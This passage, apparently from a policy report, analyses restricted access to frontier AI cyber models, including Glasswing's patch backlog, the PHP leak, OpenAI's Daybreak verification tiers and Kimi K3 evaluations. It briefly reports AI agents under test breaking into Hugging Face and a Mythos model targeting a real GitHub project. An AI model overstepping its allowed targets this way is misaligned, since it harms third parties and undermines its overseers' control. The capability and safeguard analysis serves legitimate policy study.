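Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and those who searched the selected firms' products now had to compete with internal teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams who had been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

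The decline per person is small, about one fewer flaw every two years for a researcher who had worked mainly on the selected firms' code, and part of it may continue a trend that began in 2025. These firms didn't lose outside help overall, because newcomers sent them many more reports.

The shift brought some free security research to firms without access. The displaced researchers also reported more flaws in Chinese products, though that estimate is based on few people. If the pattern holds, part of Glasswing's benefit reached companies that Anthropic had excluded. This research is still a poor substitute for access, because the researchers work with weaker tools and choose their own targets, and the vendor still has to write every fix. Under China's reporting rule, the Chinese state also learns early about the additional flaws.

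### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic's published figures on open-source projects show a bottleneck between finding flaws and patching them, which Mosk's data cannot show. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

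Some of the patched flaws were very serious. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank or an email provider.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day period for a fix, maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and the model was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and many maintainers are volunteers.

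The first reason should have faded by November. The table compares the totals Anthropic published on 22 May with its latest totals. Both cover flaws of every severity, and the last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
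| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers sped up, and the patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the queue of unpatched reports tripled because reports arrived much faster than fixes. Over those five months, Anthropic added about 650 reports and learned of about 100 patches each month. At that rate of patching, clearing the November queue would take nearly four years even with no new reports. Some reports are wrong, so the real queue is shorter.

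Checking the findings is slow too. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits its pace, and that many confirmed flaws have still not gone to maintainers for lack of capacity.

### VulnCheck's criticism

On 9 November Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, published the harshest review of these numbers so far. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". The count of fixes comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry for each finding the company has reported or plans to report. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had counted 202 fixes in September, only 15 fewer. Garrity could also attribute only 442 of the 93,450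 CVEs published worldwide in 2026 to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent, and attackers had exploited two of those 442.

Some of this criticism depends on a misreading. The 37,966 findings are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced before anyone checked it. A maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported, so reported flaws are a fairer base. The count of 217 is lower than the 629 patches in Anthropic's summary of the same date, probably because a flaw counts as fixed in the ledger only at a later stage.

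Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic defines as second records of flaws it had already found. Garrity also took these to be flaws that other people had found first. Other people do sometimes find flaws before Anthropic does. In June, VulnCheck pointed to ledger entries where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before.

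Anthropic acknowledged in November that many findings it had already reported were duplicates, so maintainers had spent time on the same flaw twice. Removing the duplicates and some withdrawn findings lowered several of its totals.

The claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real also needs care. It applies only to the candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that were already known or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 went out without that review. Anthropic has since shifted more of this work to maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that lets them request a scan and sort through the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

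Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that had become public, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. One project can't represent all 680, but these false alarms are the strongest part of VulnCheck's case, because checking the reports was the step that took the most work, and Anthropic is passing more of it to people who are already short of time.

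The low number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence, though Garrity takes it as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers use only about 1 per cent of all published flaws within three months, which would be about four of these 442. The two that were exploited are too close to that figure to show a meaningful difference. A low number could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

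Finally, the ledger covers only part of Glasswing. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products, according to the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). CNA reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than all the CVEs published worldwide in 2026 by early November. Many of these flaws must be in private systems or online services, where flaws rarely get a CVE, and others may still be unfixed. The figure comes from a survey of partners, and outsiders cannot check it.

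### What happened when word of the PHP flaws leaked

PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, suffered both a shortage of maintainers and a failure of secrecy in October 2026. Two flaws let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The main one arose when PHP ran out of memory halfway through setting up its data and then treated the incomplete data as valid while cleaning up.

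A developer had noticed signs of this problem in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), nobody knew of a practical attack at the time, each proposed fix risked breaking other software, and the team could not agree on which to use. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reported that PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

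Outside money and restricted models did reach PHP before the crisis. In May The PHP Foundation (2026), which pays for much of the language's development, announced a security team funded by Alpha-Omega, an effort that Anthropic supports. The team used Claude Mythos and OpenAI's tool Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). People still made every decision and worked on every patch. They also had to handle more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

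On 11 August, the security company Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the underlying flaw. The fix came 71 days later, on 21 October. It would have been about six weeks late under the 30-day target that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from January.

PHP had planned to release the fix on 22 October and had given it early to the distributors who package PHP for users. On 20 October the flaws' identifiers began to circulate online with an exaggerated severity score. One self-employed consultant who posted them later said that a contact had claimed there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. No technical details had leaked yet, but PHP brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack.

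On the morning of 21 October Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, released repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that he had consulted other researchers and that the release was open to everyone, not only customers. Even so, people who did not use Chainguard's versions were exposed for those hours. Any head start has this drawback if attackers can learn from what the first group does, and each additional organisation that knows the secret might reveal it.

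Attackers may not have needed the leak. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the identifiers circulated, and nobody has explained how the attacker knew.

The damage was much smaller than many had feared. The Metropolitan Police in London, Dutch government services and Australia's cyber agency took websites offline as a precaution. About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted break-ins but only a handful of confirmed ones, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Luck played a part, because an exploit that works on one server usually has to be adapted for the next. Hacktron found that frontier models could do this in hours, so the next flaw of this kind may do more damage.

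The worst confirmed case was an attack on 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, two of which belonged to an organisation with links to the US government. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, which a small outside group maintains. Palo Alto Networks was a Glasswing launch partner with months of access to Mythos Preview, but a flaw in PHP still exposed its customers.

### Total risk, and who gained

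No available evidence shows that Glasswing had reduced or increased the number of attacks by the autumn of 2026. The best argument for a benefit is that attackers who later get equally good models will be unable to use the flaws that selected firms have repaired, provided that users have installed the patches. But thousands of reported flaws have no known patch, and attackers with similar models could find them too.

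The gains went first to the largest vendors, especially Google and Microsoft, which found many more of their own flaws with a tool that their competitors could not buy. Their customers everywhere gained too, because a patch for Windows or Chrome works the same in Nairobi or Shanghai as in Seattle. This supports Anthropic's defence of its list, though the defence is strongest for products that update themselves. When the PHP fix came out, 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received regular support.

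Customers of the excluded firms gained least. The exploited flaws in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras. The first sign of an attack typically appears 175 days after a flaw is published, so the vendor often has time to make a fix and the owner to install it. When devices stay unpatched, criminals add them to large networks of hijacked machines, which can attack targets anywhere, including customers of the firms that Anthropic selected.

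## Two alternatives to a selected list: verified users and open-weight models

Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing itself, but two other developers didn't draw up such a list. OpenAI lets people and organisations apply for access to its cyber models and checks who they are. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the trained parameters of its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, so people can use the model without anyone's approval.

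### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI began its programme on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals who passed an automated identity check got ordinary models that refused fewer security requests, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it would extend its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In that day's post, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company objected to "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". It proposed to rely on clear, objective criteria and identity checks, and to automate more of the process over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber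 tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI nevertheless gave the model it introduced that day, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and it has restricted every later cyber model too. In May it gave defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was not much better at security work than the public GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the company had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less.

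The later cyber models are also more skilled. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, scored 48.5 per cent on a test of exploit writing, compared with 32.1 per cent for the previous cyber model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that the new model also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, a range of security products that OpenAI launched in May. In August the company split access into two levels, Daybreak Blue for everyday defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research.

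### How OpenAI checks an applicant

An individual first needs a paid account and the stronger login protection OpenAI requires, including a physical security key, a small device the user needs to log in. Persona, an identity-checking company, then checks a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI makes the decision, weighing identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

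OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer route for organisations. The organisation fills in a form, Persona checks that the business is genuine, and OpenAI decides whether it is suitable and for which level of access. An administrator must then switch on access for particular employees or projects. Red customers must use single sign-on, so that the employer controls every login. By default, OpenAI accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has registered.

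These checks can establish who an applicant is but not what the applicant will do later, so OpenAI also monitors use and forbids work on systems that the user has no permission to test.

The table gives OpenAI's rules as of late November. "Fewer refusals" means that the model and its filters turn down less security work.

| | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
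| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

Red access gives users far more help than Blue with advanced work such as exploit development. In OpenAI's August test, reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95 per cent of requests for such work. The general model it was built on completed 2 per cent with Blue access, barely more than the 1.5 per cent it completed without approval. Blue's low score is partly intentional, and the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with analysing malware or checking a patch. Approved users can also get help with simpler exploits. In an example that OpenAI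 published in May, GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw for an ordinary user, but wrote one for a user with the level of access that preceded Blue.

Blue has also fallen behind as the models have improved. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical" on its own scale of cyber capability, and that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). By late November, Blue made no difference to how GPT-6.2 Astra, the current flagship, handled security requests. OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse Blue users less often. Until then, it reserves its strongest tools for organisations it has approved individually, much as Anthropic does.

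### What a refused applicant can do

OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Customers may not build Daybreak into services for outsiders, but there is a separate partner programme for that.

In August, OpenAI stated in its rules that verification "does not support retries or appeals". By late November, an applicant could try again if the website offered another attempt, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or describe the checks behind it.

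Also in August, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. One of them described the experience in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The user had held access for more than a month, lost it without notice and reapplied on the advice of support staff, then got a message that the account might be ineligible. Support confirmed the original error but said it could not restore the earlier approval. This is only the user's version of events, and OpenAI may have had a good reason for the ineligibility message, but the user had no way to find out what it was.

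OpenAI's system is less arbitrary than a hand-picked list, because anyone in a region it serves can apply and many of the requirements are public. By September it had approved about 2,000 organisations, ten times as many as Glasswing had in June, though Blue approval gives access to much less than Glasswing membership did. But OpenAI wrote the requirements and has already changed them. It also decides how much an applicant would strengthen the "ecosystem", which is a subjective criterion. Under Bovens's test, OpenAI should give refused applicants an explanation and someone to complain to, but it offers neither.

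### The August letter and the $1 billion pledge

On 27 August, more than 100 companies published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026), as well as Google (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The companies warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and wanted hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI through trusted security providers.

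In the version on OpenAI's website, the signatories also call on frontier AI companies, several of which had signed, to provide "responsible model access", significant funding and training. "Responsible" could describe either Anthropic's list or OpenAI's identity checks, so both companies were able to sign without settling who should decide on access.

A week later OpenAI pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to American water systems and grid operators, along with local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wanted recipients to use the money within six months and planned to extend the offer to partner countries. It also began a pilot to give some recipients hands-on help, working with an organisation that shares threat information among thousands of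 American public bodies.

OpenAI's $1 billion pledge reaches the small organisations that Anthropic's first list mostly missed, and its face value is ten times that of Glasswing's original credits. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out that the pledge consists of credit for OpenAI's own products. It therefore probably costs the company much less than $1 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* noted that the pledge also installs OpenAI's models in the systems behind water treatment and regional banking. A utility that reorganises its security work around free credit will have to pay or find a replacement when the credit runs out.

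### Kimi K3 and the government tests

An open-weight model has no gatekeeper. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its parameters under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before its parameters were published. Their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), compared it with closed models, whose parameters stay private.

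One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. It measures how far a model gets through the stages of developing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

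The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once. Four closed models sold to the public had also completed it, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten.

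The evaluators described these results as preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber skill on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was built with a path through it and had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access. Kimi K3's one success therefore suggests that it can sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network once somebody has given it access.

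The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without special access has to choose between Kimi K3, which is weaker but cooperates, and a stronger American model that often refuses. For that criminal, the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores, and Kimi K3 may even be more useful.

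### The measured lag and Anthropic's forecast

In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. One way to check this forecast is the method in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matches an open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their release dates. The lag of four to seven months that Mosk cites comes from this study. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

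If the shorter lag held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, earlier than Anthropic expected. Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos Preview, was still well behind the leading closed models. The method can't measure the lag for Mythos Preview until an open-weight model matches it. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump needed computing power that Chinese laboratories lack, the lag could grow again.

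Closed rivals came out sooner. GPT-5.5 was released in the same month as Mythos Preview, although it scored lower on ExploitBench in Mosk's comparison. These rivals have their own safeguards and access rules, so their release did not give attackers unrestricted use of a comparable model. Glasswing's head start depends much more on when somebody releases an equal model without such limits.

### Does restriction slow attackers more than defenders?

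The best argument for restriction is that it can be undone. A developer that has been too strict can admit more defenders later, but it can't withdraw parameters that people have already copied. Restriction also gains time, which helps defenders more than attackers if vendors use it to repair flaws. Identity checks are also harder for attackers to pass, since a water utility can easily prove what it is and which systems it owns, while a criminal has to fake an identity or steal an account.

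Mosk's results partly fit this argument, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws weakens it, because delaying attackers achieves little if maintainers can't fix the flaws in time.

Restriction does more harm when an organisation is already under attack and needs a capable model immediately. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, guardrails prevented closed models from helping the defenders, and an open model helped instead. Incident responders have to examine the attacker's code and commands, which a filter can easily misclassify as an attack. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now allow incident response at their lowest approved level. But an organisation that hasn't applied beforehand must apply during the attack, and even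 Anthropic's two-day target for a decision is a long time to wait with an intruder in the network.

Some researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. TechCrunch reported the complaint, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) summarises it. The complaint is partly right. Researchers can download the same models, but a defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works.

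Low prices also help attackers make up for a weaker model by letting them try more often. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with two earlier Claude models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. Repeated attempts don't help if a model can't do a step at all, but they do help if it succeeds one time in ten, as Kimi K3 did.

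Restricting access therefore probably favours defenders when the task is finding flaws in widely used software, because fixes from a few hundred vendors can protect everyone. It is more likely to favour attackers when the task is responding to incidents or testing an organisation's own systems, because every organisation must do that work itself. This supports giving many defenders the best models for defensive work while tightly controlling exploit development. Anthropic's Defense Access is close to this approach because it includes Mythos models, although its filters still block many requests. Daybreak Blue follows the same idea but leaves OpenAI's flagship model under standard safeguards.

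### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments have restricted security technology before, and the restrictions have often harmed lawful users. Until 1996, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export it. Browser makers therefore offered a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days, using about 120 workstations, to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser.

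The controls did little to keep strong encryption inside the United States. Foreign programmers wrote their own, and supporters of the American encryption program PGP took its source code abroad in printed books and scanned it. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000, but the weak settings remained in much software. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted them, which put visitors at risk in the United States as well as abroad.

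A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but few organisations have the computing power to train a frontier model. Restricting access can therefore keep such a model scarce for months. Once a developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, though, people can copy it as easily as they copied the encryption program PGP.

The other precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 they agreed to control tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", partly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined the software by what it did, and security researchers' tools often do the same things. When the US Department of Commerce proposed its version in May 2015, Google objected that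 it might need thousands of export licences for ordinary research. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because the licensing rules were too complicated.

The department received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and dropped its draft. In 2017 the member countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from some of the controls, and American rules with similar exceptions took effect in 2022.

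OpenAI and Anthropic have reached a similar compromise by relaxing their limits for defensive work. The Wassenaar countries took four years to correct their rule, much longer than the lag AISI measured between closed and open-weight models. A company can change its access rules in a day, but neither developer has to publish a draft and hear from the people it would affect, as the Department of Commerce did.

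## Which countries received access, and the charge of technological colonialism

The twelve launch partners that Anthropic named in April 2026, including itself, are all American. Most of the other 40 or so organisations that received Mythos Preview were also American, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, which mentions Britain as the only other country with access at that stage. Leicht's *Cut Off*, an essay on why frontier AI will become scarce, describes officials in allied capitals scrolling down the list of partners and finding only American corporations. Foreign banks, regulators and governments asked Anthropic for access, or at least for a briefing on the flaws it had found. A bank that knows about a flaw in a supplier's product can disconnect the product or demand a fix, but it needs access to search its own code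 with the model.

### The June list and what became of it

Anthropic did not name the "more than 15 countries" in its June expansion, as Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* points out. People who spoke to the Financial Times named fourteen: Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States and Britain in the Five Eyes alliance; France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden; and India, Japan and South Korea. The United States and Britain would bring the total to sixteen, so the list may be complete.

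A country needed only one member organisation to appear on the list, although headlines announced that India had "got access". In South Korea, the Financial Times identified Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as recipients. Press summaries of its report name no recipients in India or Japan. Belgium's known recipients were the securities settlement company Euroclear, the payments network Swift and NATO, all international institutions with headquarters there. The number of countries is therefore a poor guide to how many hospitals or water companies in them could use the model.

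Ten days after the expansion, the US export-control directive interrupted it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early members, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept Mythos Preview. When the government lifted the order on 30 June, Mythos 5 came back first for a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Foreign institutions were still waiting for clarity in the following months. The June list therefore probably overstates how much access organisations outside the United States had over the summer.

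On paper, foreign companies' access improved on 6 October, when Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 into all three tiers of its new verification programme. Foreign companies can apply for the two lower tiers without a US government review. But Anthropic also let existing Glasswing members keep their models, which favours American members if they were the ones who had Mythos 5 in the summer.

### Britain, the European Union and Australia

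Government testers use access to measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, so that officials can warn others, while companies use it to repair their own software. A country can have one kind of access without the other. In June, for instance, organisations in seven EU member states were reportedly joining Glasswing while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating.

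AISI, the British government's tester, was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos. In September, Anthropic left it out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, which it had not done with any earlier model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI might do the same and that Anthropic had held back a second model. AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

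LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Washington had asked the companies to withhold the models, but reversed course in October after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Narayan then confirmed AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

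ENISA waited longer. Anthropic offered access in late May, but months of argument over its type and scope followed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) dates the end of those talks to 10 September, when the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already out. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* quotes the Commission's spokesman as saying that ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

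Australia's security agencies were also excluded at first, as were Australian citizens working on AI in the United States. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reported in November that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, thought it wrong to withhold Mythos from Five Eyes partners and wanted them to have priority. Her proposal would help Australia but would also formalise lower priority for Indonesia and Kenya.

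### The bar on Chinese and Russian companies

Anthropic doesn't supply its models to companies in China or Russia. In September 2025 it extended the bar to any company more than half owned by firms from such countries, even if the company operates elsewhere. Its main stated reasons were that the law in those countries can force firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that firms there could use its models to build competing ones.

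The US government has also tightened controls on computing power. Under a rule issued in November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The rule doesn't govern who may use Claude. It also cancelled an older scheme that would have required a licence for chip exports to every country, so the formal limits on buying chips became looser for most of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

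### Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

None of the countries on the June list is in these three regions. The full membership is not public, so a bank or utility there may have had access to the model without anyone reporting it.

The best-documented case concerns the ordinary public version of Claude. Until late September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of Congo who opened it saw a notice that it was not available in their region. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how they got around this with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. The Congolese ministry for the digital economy then announced that Claude was officially available and attributed this to its own outreach to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed.

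The Mythos story alarmed some South Africans. Lesetja Kganyago, governor of the central bank, asked an audience in September to imagine "a swarm of super-smart and tireless agents" breaking into the country's payment system. SABC News' *African countries must establish robust safety barriers* reports that he urged African states to set up safeguards quickly. His warning does not establish that any South African bank applied for access to Mythos or was refused it.

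The table separates government bodies from other organisations.

| | Government bodies | Companies and other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI tested the first Mythos model, missed Mythos 5.1 in September and was testing new models again in October | Reports mention access before June but no recipients |
| European Union | ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, without Mythos 5.1 | Seven member states on the June list |
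| Australia | No access at first; Washington later relaxed its order in part | On the June list |
| India, Japan and South Korea | No access reported | On the June list; only South Korean recipients named |
| China and Russia | No access | No access |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | No access to Mythos reported | Public version of Claude from September 2026 |

### Where the charge of colonialism comes from

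Scholars were comparing technology companies to colonial powers well before Mythos. The best-known version is by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they describe four parts of historical colonialism: colonisers took resources, built unequal economic relations to keep them coming, kept most of the gain and spread ideas that made all this look natural. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now appropriate human life by turning it into data, and they call this data colonialism. They locate its two centres in the United States and China, and think it exploits people in rich countries as well as poor ones.

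Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac brought a related idea to AI researchers in "Decolonial AI" (2020). Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. "Decolonial AI" uses the word coloniality for power relations that outlast formal colonial rule. Its examples include poorly paid data labellers, companies that test systems in countries with weak legal protection, and AI ethics guidelines that come mostly from wealthy states.

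The fullest reporting on the comparison is in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. She interviewed Kenyan workers who had read violent and sexual text for low pay so that OpenAI could build a content filter, and Chileans who opposed a data centre because of the water it would use. Hao argues that AI companies resemble empires because they claim resources that belong to others, exploit labour, dominate the production of knowledge and justify themselves with a civilising mission.

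Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. That concern is useful for judging arguments about which countries received access, because a government agency can receive a model without making any citizen safer.

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanger (2026) compares frontier developers to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown took over. She calls today's version the "AI Raj". She allows that Anthropic's decision in April to hold the model back may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made the decision with no public deliberation and no body to answer to.

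Apart from Stanger's essay, these works are more about data, labour, land and human dignity than about a security tool that a company withholds. The charge can be divided into claims about extraction, dependence, rules made elsewhere and a mission used as justification. These four claims apply to security access to very different degrees.

### Extraction

The older literature on technological colonialism centres on extraction, which is the part of the charge that fits restricted access least well. A bank in Nairobi that never receives Mythos hands over no data and pays no fee, and its complaint is that it was denied access.

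A better version of the claim concerns the training data. Language models learn from public text and code, some of which people in the excluded countries wrote. Stanger cites figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, showing that the bandwidth AI crawlers used to copy its archive rose by 50 per cent while visits by human readers fell. On this view, a Congolese programmer who contributed to an open-source library helped to train a model that they could not legally use. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to public models and would remain even if Anthropic had admitted every bank in the world to Glasswing.

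Organisations that get access may have to hand over sensitive information about their own defences. Anthropic's verification programme requires it to retain participants' data to monitor for misuse, though some customers are exempt and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. A foreign grid operator's prompts may describe the weak points of a national power system, and they will normally be held by an American company subject to American courts. Calling this colonial extraction would be an exaggeration, since the operator chooses to apply and gets a useful tool in return, but a defence ministry would have good reason to hesitate.

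### Dependence

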